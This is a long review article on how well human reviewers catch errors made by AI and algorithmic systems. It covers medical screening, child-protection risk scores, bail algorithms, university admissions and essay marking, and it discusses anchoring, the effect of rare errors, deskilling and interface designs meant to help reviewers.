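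However, the difference in cancers that appeared between screenings could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at that next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or how many women received treatment they didn't need. It also tested only one AI system in one country.

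Doctors have made similar gains in colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted suspicious spots, compared with 40.4% without it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because the doctor can check a marked spot just by looking at it, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

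Some favourable results come from tests in which the AI made no errors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. On their own, the physicians identified 54.8% of the subtle collapsed lungs. After seeing the AI's alerts, they had either identified the collapsed lung or would order a CT scan in 85.0% of these cases. The study used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so a physician who ordered a scan after every alert would have had a perfect score, even with no ability to tell a correct alert from a wrong one.

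### How both results can be true

Experiments with planted errors measure how often doctors catch the AI's mistakes, while screening trials measure the overall results of doctors using an AI that is mostly right. AI can improve those results even if it makes doctors worse at finding the cases it misses. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer and the AI flags 900 of them. Doctors working alone would find 70% of the cancers, or 700. With the AI, they find 80% of the cancers it flags but only 40% of those it misses, for a total of 760.

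| | Cancers the AI flags | Cancers the AI misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cancers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Found without AI | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Found with AI | 720 | 40 | 760 |

A trial would correctly show that readers find 60 more cancers with the AI, and an experiment limited to the cancers the AI misses would correctly show their success rate falling from 70% to 40%. The benefit and the harm also go to different women. Compared with readers working alone, readers with the AI find cancer in 90 more of the women whose cancers it flags and in 30 fewer of the women whose cancers it misses.

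In this example, the AI stops being useful if it misses more than a quarter of the cancers. The gain is 10 percentage points on each cancer it flags and the loss is 30 points on each one it misses, so they balance when it flags three for every one it misses. The AI in the Nottingham experiment missed 14 of the 40 cancers because the researchers had chosen a set with many errors. That choice made the catch rate easier to measure, but the experiment gives little evidence of the total benefit in ordinary screening.

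As with the teachers, radiologists could catch a larger or smaller share of errors in real work than in these experiments. Errors are much rarer in ordinary screening, so radiologists may have less reason to look for them. MASAI can't settle this, because its detection rates don't show how many cancers the AI missed and the readers found. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much the human readers improved on the AI.

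A successful trial also doesn't guarantee good results if the AI later stops working properly. Suppose a new scanner produces images that the AI reads badly, so that the AI misses 40% of the cancers instead of 10%. If the readers carry on as before, they will find 640 of the 1,000 cancers, 60 fewer than without the AI. They could prevent this by noticing the change and relying on their own judgement, but few participants in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment noticed even a complete failure.

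Hospitals have used an AI system without recognising how badly it performed. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge the system's accuracy across a whole hospital.

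## What happens when institutions put a person in charge of an algorithm?

Like the hospitals that adopted the sepsis model, a child protection agency in Pennsylvania used a system with an undetected fault for some time. The staff who used it still often made sound decisions.

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and a call screener decides whether the county should investigate each report or close it. In August 2016, the county began showing screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates how likely each child is to be taken from home, and another estimates how likely somebody is to call about the child again. The screener sees the highest score for any child the call concerns. If the first model gives any child a score of 18 or more, the system labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wants to close it needs a supervisor's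 approval.

Some scores were wrong because database queries for the input data had wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long record could look as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Screeners coped best with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits supported these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. Screeners investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they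 saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of the calls that had it by mistake. They were therefore more likely to override a wrong label than a correct one, but most families with a wrong label still faced an investigation.

This is the strongest field evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors. The screeners were trained staff handling real reports, and nobody had planted the errors. But the 43% isn't quite a catch rate. A "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, and even a correct score can be a poor guide to a child's safety. Overriding a correct label isn't necessarily a mistake either, because the caller may have described something that wasn't in the model's data.

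### What the screeners could see

The fault corrupted the score but not the records. Screeners had heard the call and could find the family's real history in the county's data system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this information and experience probably helped, along with having time to look. They question whether screeners who started after 2016 would do as well.

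The screeners may have compensated for the bad scores without looking for errors. Someone who reads the file and forms their own view will disagree with a wrong score more often than with a right one, even without suspecting a fault. That would explain why the fault remained in place. The tool displayed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had also listed the data behind the number, screeners might have spotted the false zeros. But they might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

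Child protection workers can also make better decisions when they have a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29% when workers had an algorithm's support. The workers also examined other case information more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Like the breast screening trial, both trials measured each tool's overall benefit, not how many of its errors people caught.

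### Bail judges who override the algorithm

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation when making this decision. The judges handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

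Each judge got a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report also included the recommendation, the defendant's criminal history and details that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. Sometimes a court officer had added a warning, for example about mental illness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes.

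The people overseeing the algorithm overrode it in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

To find out whether the overrides were right, the researchers had to deal with two problems. The first is that a judge may be more lenient than the algorithm's designers, which is a difference in policy, not an error. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those released miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm could also have released 80, by choosing those with the lowest scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

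The second problem is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. The judge may have jailed some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would have released. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone whose score fell in a given range. How those defendants behaved gives a good estimate of what similar defendants jailed by other judges would have done.

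On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and in similar cases, so the court couldn't have identified them from their override rates. They also had similar years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their use of facts that the algorithm lacked set them apart. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone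 on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

These conclusions assume that judges should consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, as the law in this city requires. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the successful 10%, so the court can't easily allow only those judges to override the algorithm.

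### A judge who did better than the recommendations

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm performed worse than the judge it advised. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, showed the judge a risk assessment in some cases and not in others. The assessment recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court.

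The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. The recommendations therefore had some influence but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following every recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have meant demanding cash from more people who weren't going to offend.

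The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they make different comparisons. In the Dane County cases where the judge didn't see the assessment, it recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, and the judge imposed cash bail about 25% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared those harsher recommendations, without adjustment, with the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues would first have adjusted the algorithm to match the judge's leniency. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend cash bail too often because its threshold is too low. A judge who overrides it may then be correcting for the threshold, which the court could also fix by changing one number.

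Recommendations can affect judges in ways other than by informing them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. One possible explanation is that a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation has less to fear if the decision goes wrong. The public scrutiny of an election also seems to make judges follow algorithms more often without using them better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, but the rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed. After the vote, the judges returned to their usual habits.

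*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### When a score changes what people care about

In a bail decision, an algorithm's risk score estimates only the risk of releasing the defendant. In many courts, the judge has to weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail does to a family.

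Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* reports an early online experiment in which people predicted defendants' behaviour less accurately than a risk assessment, even when they could see its predictions. They couldn't judge how accurate the assessment was, and seeing it led them to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

For a second experiment, Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 members of the public. Some estimated risks, and others decided whether to detain defendants or to refuse applicants a government loan for home repairs. Half of the participants saw an algorithm's risk estimate. By comparing the groups, the researchers could separate the algorithm's effect on how risky people thought a case was from its effect on how much risk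 they would accept.

When people assessed loan applicants with the algorithm, their estimates of default risk became more accurate, and the average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3%. In a simulation, the better estimates alone would have lowered the rejection rate from 22.1% to 14.9%. The actual rate hardly changed, at 23.1%, because people had become more cautious. For an applicant with an estimated risk of 30%, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

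In the bail task, participants who saw the algorithm detained fewer people at low estimated risk and more at high risk. This lowered the overall detention rate but widened the gap between Black and white defendants by an estimated 1.9 percentage points. Participants didn't seem to realise that their priorities had shifted. Those who had seen the algorithm expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

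A catch rate would not reveal this change, because reviewers could correct every wrong forecast and still apply a stricter policy than the one the government had chosen. But the participants weren't judges, and their decisions sent no one to jail, so the experiment shows that a score can alter people's priorities but not how much it would alter a judge's. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) found that online participants judged most cases in under ten seconds, and that real judges' decisions depended partly on factors unrelated to the chance of rearrest.

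### Admissions officers with two possible scores

Researchers can test whether an admissions officer's decision depends on an arbitrary feature of the algorithm, even though college admissions have no correct answers against which to count the officer's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at a selective US university during its 2022 admissions round.

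The researchers built two models that used past decisions to predict whether the university would admit an applicant. The models used the same method and were about equally accurate, but one was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, typically by one or two points. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

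Applicants whose officers saw the higher of two differing scores were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect didn't grow consistently when the scores were further apart. Admission therefore didn't depend much on which model the university used.

The result offers limited reassurance, because the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed. The data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. Lee and colleagues also point out that officers may have ignored the score, or used it but disregarded small differences. Neither habit shows that they would notice a seriously wrong score.

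The university had made the score easy to disregard. It was a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and it didn't recommend a decision or eliminate anyone. The officers were experienced and also had essays and recommendation letters to read. In a system with a pass mark or a default decision, the same small difference between models could change the result before anyone read the application.

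### How exam boards combine machine and human marks

Essay scoring is more like bail decisions than admissions, because the machine's score can become the result. Goulas and colleagues list E-rater, IntelliMetric and Intelligent Essay Assessor among the widely used scoring engines. An exam board that uses such an engine can involve people in several ways.

An exam board can have a person and the machine each mark every essay, and send the essay to another person if the marks are too far apart. The board still has to pay a person to read every essay once, and the amount of extra marking depends on how large a difference it allows. Sending every difference in New Zealand's 2026 comparison to another marker would have meant re-marking about 19,400 of the 32,406 responses. Sending only differences of more than one point would have reduced that to about 5,000, but could have missed a one-point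 error at the pass boundary.

The first human marker should not see the machine's mark. NZQA's markers didn't see it, so a wrong 5 from the machine couldn't influence their own marks, as it seems to have done with the Greek teachers. The board then compares two independent marks.

A cheaper method is to let the software mark every essay and have people re-mark a random sample. Suppose the software marks 10,000 essays and gets 200 wrong. A 10% sample will contain about 20 of those errors. If the software wrongly deducted points from all 200 because they had no paragraph breaks, and the markers recognise the pattern, the board can find and correct them all. But if the errors have nothing in common, the board can correct only the 20 or so in the sample, and the other 180 remain. Sampling is therefore mainly a check on the software, and it doesn't help most students whose marks are wrong unless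 it leads to a wider correction.

### What separated the reviewers who caught errors

| | Reviewer | Available besides the score | Departures from the algorithm | Were the departures right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County | Call screeners | The call and the original records | 34% of "mandatory" labels | More frequent when the label was wrong |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 62 bail judges | A written report with extra details | 18% of recommendations | Better than the algorithm for 10% of judges |
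| Dane County | Bail judge | The case at a first court hearing | 24.5% of recommendations | Better than following every recommendation |
| Selective university | Admissions officers | Essays, letters and school records | No recommendation to depart from | No answer key |

The best and worst judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the algorithm about equally often, so override rates don't explain the differences. Having more information than the algorithm isn't enough either, because every judge there got the same kind of report and most used the additional details badly.

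The kind of error seems to matter more. In Allegheny County, the computer had the wrong facts about a family, and the screener could look up the right ones. The bail algorithm had no such fault, so to improve on it a judge had to predict a stranger's behaviour better than a formula based on data from many earlier defendants, which few people can do. Reviewers are therefore more likely to help when the system has missed or misread something they can see for themselves.

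Personal judgement can still do good or harm outside these conditions. Lee and colleagues cite research on Allegheny County in which screeners' decisions produced a 9% gap between Black and white children, compared with the 20% gap the algorithm alone would have produced. They also cite a study of Kentucky, where judges overrode the recommended default to impose harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

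A school can use the Allegheny result to decide what to show on a marking screen. Suppose the scanner loses the second page of an essay and the software gives the rest a 5. A teacher with the original paper can see that a page is missing, but a teacher with only the incomplete scan may think the 5 is fair.

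## Why do reviewers miss errors?

A teacher may accept a wrong 5 because a page is missing, but the Greek teachers left much of the error in place even with the evidence in front of them. Researchers have proposed several causes, which would produce different patterns of mistakes.

### Starting from the displayed answer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number already in view and adjust it too little. A teacher who has seen the software give an essay a 5 may look for faults that justify a 5, and will usually find some because most essays have them. The teacher's final mark should then fall between the software's mark and the one the teacher would have given alone.

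In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts moved their estimates about halfway towards the AI's advice (an average weight of 0.51), and further under time pressure. Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two equally good opinions is often better than either. It does harm when the advice is far off and people treat it as roughly right.

*Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which participants could adjust an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance percentiles. They changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by an average of 9.6 points if it was in the least accurate quarter and 11.3 points if its error was smaller. Even if all these changes were in the right direction, the worst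 estimates were still off by more than 16 points on average. Anchoring would explain this, but participants may also have been unable to tell which estimates were bad.

Anchoring doesn't depend on special respect for computers. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they were told the same wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert.

Seeing an AI's answer may also draw reviewers' attention to what it mentions and away from what it leaves out. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after errors had been planted in some of the ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of the false negatives. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

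### Checking less

People may also check less because the system has already given an answer. Skitka's flying task helps to separate this lack of effort from a lack of ability. Students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without the aid did. Both groups had the same gauges, so hard-to-read gauges can't explain the difference.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute missed errors largely to attention. People may not look at the evidence against the system, may look without taking it in, or may notice it and discount it. Inattention is worst when people have other tasks at the same time, and it affects experts as well as novices. The review describes a flight simulation in which every pilot who received a false alert shut down the engine as instructed, although they had insisted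 in interviews that they would only reduce its power.

A payment experiment gives more evidence that effort matters. People answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it, or 7% when money was at stake, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Money also led people with advice to override it more often and answer more accurately, but made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of people without advice. Since payment can't give people knowledge they lack, those with advice had probably been checking less carefully than they could.

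Checking less can be a sensible use of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who checks an AI's drafts. In one example, finding an error takes an average of five minutes and repairing it takes ten, while a missed error costs 600 minutes later. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking saves about two minutes on average. If only one draft in 200 does, it saves about half a minute, so the worker should not check at all. The error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile is:

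Break-even error rate = search time / (cost of a missed error − repair time) = 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%

This calculation includes everyone's losses. A teacher might consider only the 60 minutes they would spend on a complaint. The break-even rate is then 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, so the teacher has no personal reason to check software that gets 9 essays in 100 wrong.

The model also predicts that workers will check too little if they believe a system is better than it is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, which had nine figures in each brief to check against company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

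The experiment had no human participants, but people describe similar behaviour. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked less when they had little time, when the stakes were low or when they were confident in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". Some had decided to check less, while others hadn't noticed it at the time.

### Looking for something rare

When a system is almost always right, its errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists study this with visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

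Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital.

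The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the laboratory and the hospital. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the hospital, where they thought the patients were real.

If marking software got one essay in 200 wrong, it would make 50 errors in 10,000 essays. A teacher who missed errors at the rate radiologists did in the laboratory would catch 44 of them, but only 35 at the rate radiologists did in hospital. A school that tested its teachers on a set in which half the marks were wrong would therefore overestimate the share of errors they would catch in real work. There, a pile of 90 essays would have a 64% chance of containing no wrong marks, so a teacher could read several piles carefully and find nothing.

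The catch rate could be much lower than 35 in 50. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a phone game in which players search simulated X-rays of luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. One in 200, or 0.5%, lies between those frequencies. These figures come from a game of searching images, so they may not apply to reviewing essays.

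One of the two main explanations for the effect of rarity is that it makes people less willing to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a shift in threshold, g = −1.80), but were no worse at telling targets from other objects (no change in d′). The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

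The shift was greater when people learned after every answer whether they were right. This complicates the case for giving reviewers feedback. If the software is right 199 times in 200, most of the feedback will show that there was nothing to correct, which may make the teacher even less likely to question the next mark.

The other explanation is that people's attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. If this is the main cause, a teacher's misses should come mostly during lapses of attention, whereas a stricter threshold would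 also cause misses on essays that the teacher read attentively.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily reduce missed errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individuals missed an average of 51.1% of positive cases when only 10% of cases were positive. Combining more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses, because when most individuals miss a case, the majority verdict is wrong too.

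### Doubting oneself instead of the system

A reviewer can also notice a problem and still accept the software's mark. A teacher who thinks an essay deserves a 7 may know that the software is supposed to be 98% accurate and conclude that they must have misread the essay. If self-doubt is the cause, we would expect reviewers to accept wrong marks even after finding evidence that the marks are wrong, especially when the software's reputation is better than its current performance.

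The evidence for this is weaker than for the effects of effort or rarity. Participants' confidence fell in the heart-sound study, but Schlicker and colleagues call that finding exploratory. Von Felten and colleagues cite research in which good first impressions of an AI led people to rely on it too much, while people who overestimated their own ability relied on it too little.

A better test would give reviewers the same advice but tell them different things about the system's accuracy. The researchers would have to ask whether reviewers had noticed each error, because a good reputation can also lead people to check less, as it did in Lijo's experiment.

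### Seeing only what the system saw

An attentive and confident reviewer still needs a way to find out that the system is wrong. Suppose software misjudges 20 out of 100 essays, and a teacher working alone would misjudge 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, the teacher would correctly judge 14 of the 20 essays the software got wrong. If the same illegible handwriting misleads them both, the teacher might correctly judge only 4.

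Reviewers are less likely to make the same mistakes as the system when they have a separate source of evidence. This may be why family records helped the Allegheny call screeners and patient histories helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Some faults are invisible in any single case. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that selected patients for extra care. The software used past spending on a patient's healthcare to measure how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A nurse who reviewed one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the fault, because the software was doing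 what its designers had trained it to do.

### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge's 1983 warning about deskilling predicts that people will perform worse without a system after they have relied on it for some time.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four endoscopy centres in Poland. They compared the three months before AI became part of routine work with the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

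Whether AI caused the decline is disputed. The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else may have changed at the centres. Sánchez mentions changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations, and treats the study as an early signal. The study was the only direct evidence of deskilling he found in his search of the medical literature.

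Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for the software to highlight suspicious spots, so they searched less actively when it was off. In that case they might recover quickly once they worked without it, whereas doctors who had lost skill would need retraining. Three months of data isn't enough to tell which happened. The study also didn't measure whether doctors had become worse at catching the AI's errors while using it.

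### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also reject good advice, as the recruiters and bankers did in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed human forecasters. People tend to be less forgiving of a computer's mistakes than of a person's.

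*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research which found that people rely more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but not as much more as they should. They therefore fall further short of the best strategy as the system improves. The used-car buyers also relied on the AI too little, overriding more than a quarter of its correct advice.

Reviewers already reject some good advice, so simply telling them to be more sceptical is risky. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in experiments that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. However, the participants were non-experts doing a simulated medical task, and a school would also need to know whether a warning made its teachers reject correct marks.

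A warning that only lowers a teacher's threshold for overriding the software does the most damage when errors are rare. Suppose the warning leads the teacher to catch 80% of the software's errors instead of 50%, but also to override 21% of its correct results instead of 5%. If the software gets one essay in 200 wrong, then in 10,000 essays the teacher corrects 15 more errors than before and overrides almost 1,600 more correct results.

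## Which designs help reviewers catch more errors?

A good design should raise the catch rate with little or no rise in the wrong-override rate, unlike a warning that only makes teachers more suspicious. Many studies report only how often people agreed with the AI or how accurate they were overall, so it sometimes takes a little arithmetic to tell whether a design helped people catch errors or only made them more suspicious.

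### Explanations that people can check

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help when people and the AI are about equally accurate, so each can make up for the other's mistakes. About 100 participants in each group judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

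On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights reached 88%. Across the tasks, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations mostly made people agree with the AI more. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than those chosen by the computer.

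The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. They still had to find the mistakes the AI made with high confidence. Mishra and colleagues got a similar result with used cars, where more detail about the AI's reasoning changed how often people agreed with it but not how well they told right advice from wrong.

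*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes verification easy. To check an argument for an answer to a law school question, you more or less have to solve the question yourself. You can easily check a route through a maze, though, by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

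Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave participants mazes to solve with a simulated AI that suggested an exit and was wrong a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and a wrong route always went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares wide, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Written directions ("left, left, up") contained the same information but did no better than showing the exit alone.

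Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this as a choice about effort. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the highlighted route saves little work. In a large maze it saves a lot, if checking the route is quick. This fits Lijo's model, in which people check less when checking takes longer.

The experiment's design favoured explanations, because every wrong one had a visible flaw. But marking software that misjudges an essay may instead give a reason that is fluent and partly true. Even so, a reason that points to a particular paragraph is quicker to check than a general one.

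*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people use language models, describes a large experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because they then had something specific to check.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

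Detailed reasoning did improve doctors' diagnoses, so they seem at first to be an exception. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4, an older language model. The advice was either a plain diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

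Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's errors. Their other figures only partly support this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted more correct advice but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time without it.

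GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it reasoned in steps (80%) than in the plain version (75%). When its answers were equally good or bad in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness did favour step-by-step reasoning, so it may have some benefit beyond making GPT-4 more accurate.

The evidence against the list of five is stronger. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. A marking screen that offered "5, or possibly 4 or 6" might have the same effect on a teacher whose own mark would have been 8.

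### Warnings, confidence figures and silence

A warning can help people catch more errors if the evidence is easy to read and they only need a reason to look at it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and told a third nothing about the AI's accuracy.

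| What students heard | Wrong labels they rejected | Correct labels they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 87% | about 2% |
| "80% correct" | 80% | about 1% |
| Nothing | 71% | about 1% |

The "20% wrong" group caught more errors while rejecting hardly any additional correct labels, as a good design should. But the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only on the second half of the wrong labels, after the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. In another of the experiments, people who had the AI's help and a general warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

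Anyone who looked carefully at these samples could see the right answer, but the right mark for an essay is often less obvious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three other measures for users of language models. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants also became more confident after making poor decisions.

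The evidence for confidence figures is weaker than their popularity suggests. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study did well with them, but every group that saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so something else may explain the result. The model's raw confidence scores were also unreliable, and the researchers had to correct them before showing them to participants. A school that buys marking software would need to check whether the software's confidence scores are reliable on its own students' essays.

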